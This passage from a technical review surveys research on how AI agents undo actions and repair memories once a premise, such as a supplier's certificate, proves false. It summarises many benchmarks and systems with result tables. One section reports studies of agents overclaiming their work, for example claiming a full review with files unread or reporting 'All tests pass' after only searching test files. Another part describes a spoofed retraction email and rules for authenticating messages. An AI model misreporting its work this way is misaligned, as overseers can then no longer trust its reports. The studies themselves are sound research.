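| Logic (ProofWriter) | 53% | 29%, then 41% | 42%, then 58% |

On the priority task, the models got every answer right at first but then abandoned more than half of the answers they should have kept. In some explanations, they ruled out the candidate once the priority was gone, treating the loss of one reason to choose B as a reason against B. A model could easily make the same mistake with the warehouse slot.

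Asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3 points on average in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning them for the task helped far more. Having them write a short explanation also helped a lot, which is a reason to doubt that these rates apply to the newest models. The strongest of those usually reason at length before they act, while the ten models Park and colleagues tested are all small by current standards and include none of that kind.

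### Changes with indirect consequences

The certificate is an easy case in one respect, because the manager states plainly that it is invalid. Often the news only implies that an older belief is out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 such scenarios and placed them in long chat histories. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark then asks three kinds of question:

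- whether the user still cycles to work;
- for a bicycle maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day";
- for a commuting plan, with no mention of the bicycle or the leg.

Half of the scenarios change the fact directly, as when a user moves to another city. The other half change it indirectly, through something else that affects it, as the broken leg affects cycling. In the table, the first figure is for direct changes and the second is for indirect ones.

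| Type of question | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | 35%, 9% | 92%, 69% | 91%, 89% |
| Assumes that it does | 2%, 2% | 30%, 14% | 78%, 75% |
| Depends on it without mentioning it | 29%, 17% | 71%, 55% | 32%, 43% |
| Overall | 16% | 55% | 68% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, usually identified an outdated belief when asked directly, but it often complied with requests that assumed the belief was true. An agent with this weakness might report that B's certificate is invalid when asked, yet still place the order when a colleague writes, "Since B is certified, reorder the usual 400 units."

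CUPMEM is a memory system built by Chao and colleagues. When new information arrives, a model decides which stored beliefs it affects and marks them as outdated before anyone asks about them. CUPMEM runs on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model that scored 9% on its own. Its result is good evidence that explicitly marking beliefs as outdated can make up for a weaker model, at least when a question refers to the old belief. On ordinary requests that didn't mention the belief, Gemini 3.1 Pro without CUPMEM did better.

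The models date from March 2026 or earlier and scored from 3% to 55%, so a newer one could well exceed Gemini's result. The large gap between the first two kinds of question is more informative, because it shows that a model's answer to "Is the certificate valid?" is a poor test of whether it will act on that answer.

### Fresh reasoning and old notes

An agent that has already written down its conclusions could reuse them or work out the situation again before each action. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested these two possibilities separately. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, it received a message that a file's lock had changed, without the new setting, so it had to work that out from the full list of events, which stayed in its context throughout.

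Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule by targeting a locked one. Reasoning before each action cut this to about 2%, even when the software deleted the reasoning after every turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by only 0.5 points more, which could be chance. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern. Keeping old reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, where it cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

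Notes became harmful when a later event made them wrong. In 75 situations, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a message then announced a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times with the notes in its context and 10 times without them. Fresh reasoning made the model respond to the change more often, but it still moved the file 21 times with the notes in its context.

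The agent also followed wrong reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced its reasoning with reasoning written for a version of events in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with 4 when it had no reasoning.

This suggests having the agent reconsider the current facts before each cancellation or message in a repair, instead of working from a summary written at the start. The evidence comes from two small models from one developer and a task with four files. The approach also depends on the history still being in the context. After a month, an agent's software may have deleted the certificate and the price comparison or reduced them to a line in a summary, leaving the agent nothing to re-examine.

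### How much better models help

Stronger models do some parts of this considerably better. In SecondChance, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about its error in 74% of customer-service runs without a repair plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. It recovered unaided 16% of the time, compared with 3% for the next best model, though the two didn't face exactly the same errors. Developers have released stronger models since, so these November 2026 figures may understate what the best agents can now do.

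A larger model isn't always the safer choice, however. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that the effect of stale memories can reverse direction as models get larger. Even GPT-5.5 made harmful refunds in the MemTX tests when it worked without MemTX's checks.

### The model's repair in the supplier case

Suppose a manager tells the purchasing agent about the certificate, and the agent still has its full history and the tools to cancel orders. Nobody has tested this case, so the table lists what a careful model could do and the mistakes that seem most plausible given the experiments.

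| Step | Careful repair | Plausible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of B | Removes it | Acknowledges the news but leaves the approval in place |
| 2. Order for $20,000 | Cancels it for $2,000, then buys elsewhere | Buys elsewhere and leaves B's order in force |
| 3. Warehouse slot | Finds the other delivery and keeps the slot | Releases the slot because the order was wrong |
| 4. Email | Sends the new date once another supplier has accepted | Considers the job finished and sends nothing |
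| 5. Unrelated invoice | Leaves the payment alone | Pays again if the receipt is missing from its history |
| 6. Note about B | Withdraws it | Leaves it in shared memory |
| 7. Order for $5,000 | Finds it in the company's purchase records and cancels it for $500 | Never learns of it |

A careful model would get all seven steps right without a dependency record. But the second agent's order isn't in the purchasing agent's history, so finding it depends on the model deciding to search. The manager can remove that uncertainty by giving the agent a list of every open order with B, taken from the purchase records, which name the supplier for each order. A search for B's name won't find the customer's email, which mentions only a delivery date.

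## Can the links between beliefs and actions be recorded accurately?

Following a dependency record through the order would lead to the customer's email, provided someone had recorded that the delivery date depended on the order. Tracing, truth maintenance and MemTX's repairs all need such links. If links are missing, a selective repair can appear complete but leave bad orders in force.

There are four ways to get a link:

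| Source of the link | What it would look like for the order from B | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declares it | The agent writes "ordered because B is approved" | It leaves out a reason, or gives one it didn't use |
| Software logs it | The purchasing tool records that the agent read B's approval before ordering | The agent read the approval but didn't rely on it |
| A model infers it from text | A model reads the history and connects the order to the approval | It connects things that only share a subject |
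| Someone tests it | A person or program takes the approval away and checks whether the order survives | The check relies on a model's judgement, or on costly reruns |

### Links that the agent declares

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record in which the agent fills in its reasoning at each step. It warns that the agent may make up a coherent story afterwards, or enter plausible text that means nothing. It defends the record anyway, because doctors' case notes are also self-reported and are still useful for audits. Some entries can also be checked against the agent's log. For example, if an agent writes that it is ruling out a particular network fault, the log should contain tests for that fault.

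Agents' reports often don't match what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent claimed a full review or didn't disclose that its review was incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log showed only text searches of the test files. A purchasing agent could likewise write that it had checked a certificate it never opened.

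Even if the log shows that the agent opened the certificate, the certificate may not have influenced the decision. In the file-locking task described earlier, Mouseli and Moayedi found that agents often followed reasoning written for a different history. The model's own reasoning also worked better than a row of dots of the same length or an accurate table of the files' states. The written reasoning therefore affected what these two small models did.

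Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found a gap at an earlier stage. Agents playing poker stated their chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule they were applying and their decision. When the decision had its own labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted it in only 0.7% of cases. The apparent rate was 26.4% when a program extracted the decision from free text, largely because the text mentioned several options in passing.

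But the decision didn't always follow from the stated reasons. In about a third of the errors that Wang could classify, Haiku's estimates were plausible and its rule was correct, but its decision broke the rule. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7% to break even by matching the bet. Its rule was to raise if the gap was more than five points, but it only matched the bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Almost all such errors (99.5%) were on the cautious side, so caution was influencing decisions without appearing in the rule. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They also made up a much smaller share of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors (8%).

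A dependency record built from Haiku's answers would list the odds and the rule as reasons for a decision they didn't support. Asking the model for premises and decisions in separate fields at least lets a program detect the mismatch.

A reason that didn't influence the agent can still justify its action. Suppose the agent chose B because B came first in the list, then wrote that B was certified and cheapest. If both statements are true, the company has no reason to cancel the order. Leaving out a premise that the order depends on, such as the approval, is a more serious mistake.

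### Links that software logs

Software can record actions without relying on the agent's account of them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that by default there is no independent record to compare with an agent's own log, so an auditor may be unable to discover an action that the log omits. The purchasing tool or the bank can supply an independent record.

Such records are better evidence of what happened than of what the agent relied on. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) proposes grading every link as observed in the log, declared through added logging, or inferred from an assumption. Even an observed link shows only that two steps touched the same resource, "not proven reliance". In runs from one customer-service benchmark, the log didn't show which earlier database reads each change had used, so Zhao linked each change to all earlier reads. The weakest assumption is that every step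 used every earlier one, which is the context-window problem again. A job with *n* steps then has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 19,900 for 200 steps.

Zhao also tested whether the observed links helped predict which runs would fail. He made altered records in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. In all six collections of runs, the observed links predicted failure no better than the altered ones after correction for multiple tests. The test therefore gives no evidence that the observed links were right, but it doesn't show that they were wrong either. Two of the four measures that Zhao took from each record couldn't differ between the original and altered versions, and predicting failure is a different task from choosing what to undo.

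### StateGraph

A model can also look for links in the text of a finished run. *FALAT* (2026), for example, prompts a model to label pairs of steps with relations such as follow-up, correction or no influence. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of each proposed link. Its system, StateGraph, works on an agent's long-term memory.

In one of their examples, the memory says that a parcel is going to 12 Elm Street, that the courier label uses this address, that the label's route implies delivery on Thursday, and that an email announcing Thursday is waiting to go out. It also mentions a handwritten gift note. The customer then changes the address to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph handles the change in four stages:

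1. It marks the old address as stale, because the new message contradicts it. Nothing contradicts the label, the date or the email.
2. It collects pairs of statements that might be linked. It looks for a shared subject or task, a recorded derivation, a tool that turned one into the other, a plan that assumed one of them, a shared time window, or words such as "because". A model then decides which statement in each pair depends on the other.
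3. For each pair, the model judges whether the second statement would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all the other evidence stayed the same. If the second would fail, the link is *strict*. If the first statement contributes but its loss wouldn't defeat the second, the link is *weak*. If the first makes no difference, there is no link.
4. StateGraph follows the links from the stale address. A statement with a strict link to a failed one becomes stale, or due for recalculation, unless it has independent support. A statement with only a weak link and no other support becomes uncertain, and the search goes no further along that path.

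The label, the Thursday estimate and the email became stale in turn, while the gift note stayed current. This resembles Doyle's relabelling, except that StateGraph had to find the links first.

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves, and compared it with their own reimplementation of CUPMEM, the memory system from the STALE experiments. The table leaves out ten cases that had nothing to propagate and gives F1 scores for the other 40. Depth is the number of links from the changed fact to the furthest statement it affected. The F1 score is high only if a system finds most of the affected statements and wrongly withdraws few others.

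| Depth | Cases | StateGraph | CUPMEM | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 82.7% | 75.8% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 15 | 79.3% | 62.9% | 16.4 |
| 3 or more | 10 | 75.1% | 49.1% | 26.0 |

StateGraph used 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 90,600 tokens and 341 seconds for CUPMEM. Simple retrieval from memory used 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds but scored far lower. StateGraph withdrew 5.2% of the statements it should have kept, compared with 19.0% when the question in stage 3 was removed.

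The links were much less accurate than these results suggest. StateGraph proposed 62.5% of the true links as candidates, and its final set of links had an F1 score of 61.7%. If the missing links had been spread evenly, it would have missed about 58% of the affected statements in a three-link chain, but it missed only 10.8% of affected statements across all depths. Wang and colleagues explain that a missing link doesn't lower the main score if the statement it leads to stays valid anyway. Most of the missing links presumably led to such statements, which may not be true in a real agent's memory.

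People also found the links hard to classify. Two annotators' agreement on the type of dependency was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In StateGraph, a single model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so it can make the same mistake at each stage. This version of the paper doesn't report whether agents then took the right action, because the surviving records were too incomplete to reconstruct those results. A pending action depended on the change in 36 of the 50 cases, so the omission matters for anyone who wants to use StateGraph to stop an order or an email.

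### Testing a step by replacing it

StateGraph's test prompts a model to imagine that a premise is missing. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the run itself. For each step of a failed run, a model writes three small corrections. The system replaces the original step with each correction and reruns everything after it. If any of the three makes the run succeed, CausalFlow counts the step as responsible for the failure and keeps the successful correction that changes the least text.

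CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. In the two browsing tasks, a model predicted the result instead of rerunning the steps. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each of these two tasks, 91% and 86% were correct.

This shows where a correction could have made the run succeed, which may not be where the error began. In the supplier case, replacing the order from B with one from a certified supplier would fix the purchase, even though the error was in the approval. CausalFlow also assumes that each step depends on all earlier ones, so it can't show which later steps to keep. Its prompts for corrections included the right answer as a reference. Removing that answer lowered results by 21 points in web search, and an agent doing real work wouldn't have it.

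Recording dependencies also made the agent less accurate. When it had to label each mathematical step and what the step depended on, it solved 75.0% of the problems before any repair, compared with 88.1% when it reasoned freely. CausalFlow's repairs brought the figure back to 88.1%. The agent used Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and now old model, so a current one might lose less accuracy.

### Writing links down at the time

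*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether, a system that records each link when the agent reaches a conclusion, because the agent has its reasons available at that point. Tether has the same lead author as StateGraph.

They tested it mainly with simulated assistants that verify and publish items such as software packages. In one history, a library passes verification because the model it uses passes, and that model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The user then asks the assistant to publish the library, which is still recorded as having passed.

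With Tether, a model saves any new verdicts after each session, along with the exact versions of the items they rest on. Before the agent sees a verdict again, an ordinary program follows its links through the whole memory. If anything the verdict rests on has failed or has a newer version, the program marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can check it again. In the main test, agents with Tether published 0.3% of the items whose failure lay somewhere up the chain of links, while agents with the same memory but no links published 62%. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything.

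Tether's model recorded 2,574 of the 2,578 true links in that test, but they were easy to record. The users stated each one outright, in the same message that asked for the verdict. Wang and colleagues also tried stating the links in a separate session:

| When the user stated the links | Links recorded | Items published despite a failure up the chain |
|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% |
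| One verification session earlier | 84% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions later | 66% | 22.1% |

Agents published 1 of 370 failing items when Tether had the complete chain of links, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model failed to record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, so there was sometimes no failure to propagate even when the links were right.

These results are good evidence that a capable model can copy down links that somebody states. Wang and colleagues didn't test links that a model would have to work out for itself. The purchasing agent would probably find the link between the certificate and the approval in the company's rules, but nobody may have written down that the customer's delivery date was based on B's order.

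### How errors add up along a chain

Missing links do more damage as chains get longer. Suppose the certificate supports the approval, the approval supports the order, the order supports an expected delivery date, and the date appears in the customer's email. If the system records each of these four links with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it has the whole chain with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

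In about a third of cases, the repair would stop before it reached the email. To capture the whole chain 90% of the time, the system would need to record each link about 97.4% of the time.

The errors may not be independent. If the system always loses all four links together, it has the complete chain 90% of the time. If it never loses more than one link per chain, the figure falls to 60%. The average accuracy of single links therefore isn't enough to predict how often a repair will be complete.

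To check the effect, Wang and colleagues deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of Tether's links at random. Agents then published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2%, respectively, of the items with a failure up the chain. These rates were close to those expected from the chance of losing at least one link in a chain of length *d*, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d* if each link has probability *p* of being lost.

A false link causes the opposite error, in which sound work appears to have lost its support. Suppose the system wrongly records that the payment of the unrelated invoice required B's approval, perhaps because the agent handled both in the same hour. When the certificate fails, the payment loses its recorded support, and so does everything that correctly depends on it, such as the ledger entry and the month's cash forecast. These errors become likely in a large record. If each of 20 sound steps independently has a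 2% chance of a false link to the certificate, the chance of at least one false link is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

A false link can also make the system keep a step it should undo. If the system wrongly records a second, independent reason for the order from B, it will keep the order even when the certificate no longer supports it.

The harm a false link does depends on what the system does with it. In Tether, a withdrawn verdict leads only to another check. When Wang and colleagues added false links equal to 20% of the recorded ones, the agents did not publish more failing items, but their checks per unaffected item rose from 0.15 to 0.30. An automatic refund request or cancellation would be harder to undo than an extra check.

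### What correct links add

Wang and colleagues tested how much correct links improve the result, using links that annotators supplied to their system, PACMI. In each of the 100 test cases, one memory supported a second, and a third used the second. When new evidence replaced the first memory, PACMI marked the second as needing verification and kept the third only as history. It then answered 3 of 300 questions wrongly, compared with 11 when the researchers switched off propagation along the links. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

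The small difference is weak evidence about larger memories. Each case had only six old memories, and the model saw up to five entries at a time. These nearly always included the new evidence, so the model could often answer correctly without the links. The cases also contained no dependent memory that should have been kept, so they couldn't test for over-retraction.

DeepRewind records these links in a graph for an agent that researches a question on the web. The graph contains sources, evidence, claims, assumptions, plans, draft passages and *commitments*, the points at which the agent accepts a conclusion. An append-only log records every change. Before the agent commits, GPT-4o predicts what the commitment would change in the graph and how hard it would be to reverse, and DeepRewind blocks risky commitments. If strong evidence later contradicts a commitment, DeepRewind withdraws it along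 with any justification that nothing else uses, and marks the plans and drafts that depended on the commitment as stale.

Abaskohi and colleagues tested these parts separately, with GPT-4o also doing the research. For one of their two benchmarks, the last column gives the share of reference findings that the agent's report contained.

| Version | Commitments that later evidence contradicted | Reference findings in the report |
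|---|---|---|
| Research agent alone | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| With the graph, but no use of it | 31.5% | 16.3% |
| With rollback, but no blocking | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| With blocking, but no rollback | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Complete DeepRewind | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Keeping a graph made almost no difference by itself. Using its links to repair drafts and plans helped somewhat, and stopping doubtful conclusions beforehand helped more. Abaskohi and colleagues didn't measure how accurate GPT-4o's predicted links were, because neither benchmark includes correct links to compare them with.

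### Tests that would settle the question

Zhao notes that no large collection of agent runs has reliable labels for what each step relied on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agents' work, likewise says that following information after an agent has transformed it through reasoning, memory or messages is an open problem. The experiments so far have used cases written for testing, simulated conversations, or real logs in which the links between beliefs and actions were unknown.

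A convincing test would use logs from agents doing real work, and would establish which actions depend on which beliefs without relying on the model that records those links. Some dependencies are built into the tools, as when a purchasing tool cannot place an order without an approval. To find others, researchers could rerun a job repeatedly in simulation, with the premise true and then false, and see which steps change. Staff who know the business could separately mark which steps they would reverse, without seeing the system's links. The reruns would show what influences the agent, while the staff would judge what justifies each step.

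Researchers could then compare declared, logged, inferred and tested links on the same logs. They should count missing and false links separately, and report how often each method finds a whole chain. They should weight errors by their consequences, because missing the $20,000 order matters more than missing an internal note.

Wang and colleagues also propose comparing correct links with links that a model infers and links that researchers corrupt at known rates. Tether's deletion test is a start, but it measured only what agents published. Repeating the test with payments, orders and messages would show how accurate a record has to be for selective repair to work better than undoing everything.

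## How much to undo, and who may order it

A company with an accurate dependency record still has to decide how much to undo. It can save sound work by undoing only the steps that are clearly no longer justified, but this may leave errors behind. Undoing everything the false premise affected leaves fewer errors, but the company then has to redo work that was never wrong.

### Dependency-guided rollback repair

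Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe a narrow repair for agents that keep memories between sessions. As the agent works, its software builds a graph of user requests, stored memories and the agent's own steps. Each link has a type, such as "cites", "supports" or "derived from". One type records only that a step came after another. Once somebody has identified a faulty memory, the repair has four stages:

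1. A program follows the links forward from the faulty memory but ignores those that record only order. An invoice payment isn't affected just because it came after the order from B.
2. For each affected step, the program looks for independent support from evidence that the fault didn't reach. If it finds any, it keeps the step.
3. It deletes the faulty memory and *quarantines* unsupported memories that repeat a detail of the fault, such as a wrong date. Auditors can still read a quarantined memory, but agents can't retrieve it.
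4. It replays the affected steps that could influence the agent's final answer, and generates a new answer.

Wang and colleagues planted false memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. The strongest alternative to rollback repair was a model judge, a language model that reads the failed run and writes a repair plan. With GPT-4o, rollback repair produced the right answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the judge. It also used 41.8% fewer model calls.

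They then loaded each repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. Of the cases that rollback repair had fixed, 26.6% failed again, compared with 12.1% for the judge. Combining the two rates gives a rough share of cases that were right both times. The table lists the figure for rollback repair first and the judge second.

| Model | Right at once | Of those, wrong when asked again | Right both times |
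|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3%, 77.3% | 26.6%, 12.1% | 63%, 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.3%, 74.0% | 9.1%, 10.8% | 67%, 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.0%, 61.3% | 6.1%, 19.6% | 62%, 49% |

Problems recurred less often after the judge's broader repair with GPT-4o, but less often after the narrow repair with the two newer models. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences for Gemini mean little. Still, the results don't support a general rule that narrow repairs fail more often later.

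Most of the recurring failures with GPT-4o came from outdated memories that a failed update had left in place. This fault came back in 78.1% of the cases where it had been fixed, compared with at most 16% for the other kinds of fault, possibly because deleting an old value doesn't supply the new one, so the memory may end up with neither. Replaying nearly the whole run cut overall recurrence to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

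Wang and colleagues also ran a stress test on 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, most of which contained two to four false memories. Rollback repair recovered 68% of the cases. The next best method, which traces faults through the run but doesn't change the stored memories, recovered 54%, and the model judge recovered 26%.

The support check in stage 2 is deliberately lenient. It keeps a step if at least one unaffected source supports any part of it. In the paper's example, a plan fixes a destination and a budget, and the program keeps the whole plan because of a source that supports only the destination.

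This check would cause trouble in the supplier case because, in effect, it treats premises that a step needs together as if either were enough. The note that B is the cheapest certified supplier needs both the certificate and the price comparison. The fault didn't affect the price comparison, so the check would keep the note, and the next agent to read it could order from B again. The check would also keep the order for 400 units if the purchasing agent had cited a stock count when placing it.

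In the 150 cases, the check kept 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined. Recurrence was almost the same with the check off, at 26.5%, so the check doesn't explain the repeated failures in these cases. This is little reassurance for a company whose notes often combine several premises.

### Withdrawing everything first

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes the broad approach. Its system first withdraws every stored item derived from the false one, including summaries, saved tool results and learned procedures. It then tries to build replacements from sound evidence. The system uses a replacement only after it has passed a set of tests and every withdrawn item it depends on has been replaced.

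Rebuilding takes work, so the system chooses which items are worth it. Suppose item *i* has value *w*ᵢ and costs *c*ᵢ to rebuild, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. The system looks for the set of items with the largest total of

*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ,

with the condition that no item is in the set without the items it needs. For example, a supplier ranking might have a net value of +6 but need a price summary with a net value of −3. Rebuilding both gives +3, so both are worth rebuilding. If the summary's net value were −7, the total would be −1 and the system would rebuild neither.

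A *minimum cut* finds the best set without trying every combination. The program builds a network that connects a source to each item with a positive value and a sink to each item with a negative one. Each connection's weight is the size of that value. Items are also linked to the things they need, with weights too large for those links to be cut. The program then separates the source from the sink by cutting connections with the smallest total weight. In the example, it can cut the ranking's connection, which gives up a value of 6, or the summary's, which accepts a loss of 3. It cuts the summary's connection and rebuilds both items.

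Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records of tool use and long tasks. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, but its design guarantees this as long as the record of links is complete. The repair results are more informative. MemoRepair restored 91% to 94% as many items as attempting every possible repair did, with 57% to 76% of the effort.

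The system restored between 5% and 45% of the withdrawn items it had a method to repair, depending on the data and the kind of change. Even attempting every repair restored less than half. The broad approach also depends heavily on how complete the record of links is. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

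Withdrawing first suits beliefs better than actions. The company can hide the note about B for an hour with almost no harm and restore it if the report was mistaken, but it might not get a canceled warehouse slot back. It makes sense to suspend doubtful beliefs broadly and at once, but to cancel orders and bookings only after checking each one for other support.

### How well the model edits

The best scope for a repair also depends on the model carrying it out. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, gave two models six workspaces, each with four linked projects whose source information changed twice. The models could edit either everything or only the items that a dependency record linked to the change, and they reviewed their own work.

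When DeepSeek Flash could edit everything, it left 18.8% of the items wrong, partly because it sometimes damaged correct ones. When the record limited what it could edit, it left 5.6% wrong. GLM Flash left nothing wrong when it could edit everything, but 2.8% wrong under the limit, because the record for one workspace lacked four links, which put two outdated items out of reach. GLM Flash fixed those too when it received messages from a program that checked every item. Limiting edits therefore protects correct items from a model that makes many mistakes, but can prevent a more accurate model from fixing everything.

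A partial repair can even make matters worse. Suppose one entry in the company's memory wrongly lists supplier B as approved, while another correctly lists a different supplier to buy from. A model that detects the contradiction might change the second entry to "buy from B", so that the entries agree but are both wrong.

To see how to prevent this, Lin and colleagues applied several acceptance rules to the same 130 edits that DeepSeek Flash had proposed:

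| Rule for accepting changes | Edits that introduced new errors | Edits that improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 13 | Not stated |
| Accept each item that fits the items it directly depends on | 5 | Not stated |
| Accept an item only if everything it depends on also passes | 0 | 67 |
| Reject the whole edit if any item fails | 0 | 48 |

The third rule gave the best balance, but it also blocked some correct changes by GLM Flash, whose edits hadn't introduced any errors.

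### Reading the records again

An agent may not need to repair its memory if it can read the current records each time it acts. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared these options on hospital records. Two small models had to list a patient's medications after Chu revoked or replaced one of the documents. Some versions of the agent kept a memory of extracted facts and summaries, which they either rebuilt completely or repaired locally. Another version kept no memory and read the current documents.

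Local repair used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding to make the correction. But the agent also used tokens to create the memory and to read it at every use. In total, local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading on a separate group of 20 patients.

Memory did better against full re-reading when the records had grown to about 10,000 tokens, becoming cheaper after 2 to 14 uses. But this was partly because the models' extractions of long documents were cut short, so some information never entered memory. Reading only the documents allowed as sources for the task was cheapest at every length.

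Re-reading may also be more accurate. When Chu replaced a medication order with one for a different strength, both models listed the new strength for all 13 patients if they re-read the records. With local repair, one model listed it for 9 patients and the other for 8. In every case they missed, the repaired memory contained the new strength, but the model left it out of its answer. Re-reading had no clear lead when a correct result also required keeping every other medication, and none of the four main tests in a follow-up with 19 patients reached statistical significance. The models had 7 billion parameters, so a current one might omit less.

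For the supplier case, this favours having agents look up B in the company's approved-supplier list before each purchase instead of relying on a saved note. If the list is right, nobody has to find and repair every copy of the note. The lookup doesn't help with the two orders B has already accepted.

### Premises that have reached other agents

Where agents do pass beliefs to each other, a retraction has to reach every agent that received the retracted belief. He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose a protocol for this in which agents share a permanent log of observations and each keeps its own graph of beliefs. An agent that shares a belief also sends references to the evidence and earlier beliefs behind it, and the receiver fetches any it lacks. Under this protocol, the second agent would receive the note about B together with its link to the certificate.

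In one example, a network fault leads an agent to believe that a database has crashed, so it shuts the database down and sends the traffic elsewhere. If an engineer restarts the database without correcting the belief, the agent shuts it down again. The protocol therefore removes the false belief, and everything derived from it, before the agent resumes work.

If a removed belief had some other valid support, a model tries to derive it again from that support alone, and a checker has to accept the result. This is stricter than keeping a belief whenever one of its sources survives. For example, the model could restore "B is our cheapest supplier" from the price comparison alone, but not the claim that B is certified.

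He and Yu report that in a simulated cloud service, agents made an average of 6.4 further errors per false alarm when engineers restored only the machines, and 0.15 when the protocol also corrected the agents' beliefs. These figures come from one recorded run, and restoring only the machines left the false belief untouched, so they show that the idea can work but not how well. The published procedure also prunes one agent's graph at a time. A company would need to send the retraction to every agent that received the belief and keep resending it to any that didn't confirm it.

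### A rule for a single step

The choice for a single step depends on what each mistake would cost. The following rule is an illustration with invented figures. Let

- *q* be the chance that the step lacks support;
- *L* be the harm of leaving it in place if it does;
- *C* be the cost of undoing it;
- *V* be the value lost by undoing it if it was sound.

Leaving the step in place costs *qL* on average. Undoing it costs *C* in every case, and also *V* if the step was sound. The company should therefore undo the step when

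*qL* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*V*.

For the $20,000 order, suppose *q* = 0.8, *L* = $6,000, *C* = $2,000 and *V* = $1,000. Leaving the order in place costs 0.8 × $6,000 = $4,800 on average. Cancelling it costs $2,000 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $2,200, so the company should cancel.

The two sides are equal when *q* = (*C* + *V*)/(*L* + *V*), which is about 43% for this order. Other steps have very different thresholds:

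| Step | *L* | *C* | *V* | Undo if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for 400 units | $6,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 43% |
| Note about B | $500, if another agent orders because of it | $0 | $20, to compare suppliers again | 4% |
| Warehouse slot | $100, for an empty slot | $0 | $900, if another delivery has nowhere to go | 90% |

On these figures, a slight doubt is enough reason to withdraw the note, but the company should keep the slot unless it is nearly certain that nothing else needs it.

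The hardest number to estimate is *q*, the chance that the report about the certificate is true and that the order depended on the certificate alone. If each of these has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, *q* is 0.81.

According to Lin and colleagues, a further check is worth paying for when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the check costs. If the company could settle the question before deciding, it would pay the $2,000 fee only in the 80% of cases where the order lacks support, or $1,600 on average. Cancelling immediately costs $2,200, so a conclusive answer is worth up to $600. If *q* were 43%, where the choice is closest, the answer would be worth about $1,700.

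The rule assumes that undoing a step removes all of its harm, which isn't true of the customer's email. It also treats the steps separately, but if the report about B is false, the company will be wrong about both orders, so one phone call to the certifying body can prevent two mistakes.

### Whose word is enough

A competitor could email the purchasing agent and claim that B's certificate is forged. If the agent cancels because of that email, the company loses $2,500 and B loses two orders. A retraction therefore needs evidence that the premise is false and must come from someone entitled to order the change.

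*NAQD Env* (2026) presents a test environment with explicit rules for this. The agent has prepared several actions but not yet carried them out. As messages arrive, it must suspend the actions that have lost their support, keep the rest, and resume a suspended action only after a valid repair. The rules treat messages differently according to what they ask for and whether they are authenticated:

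| Message | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated report that some evidence has failed | Suspend the actions that need it, and keep those with other support |
| The same report, unauthenticated | Change nothing, and report the message |
| An order to stop or a withdrawal of permission, even if weakly authenticated | Suspend the actions it covers |
| A document that claims to give the agent more permission | Change nothing, and report it |
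| Notice that a fault has been repaired | Resume only if the notice is authenticated and names the earlier fault |

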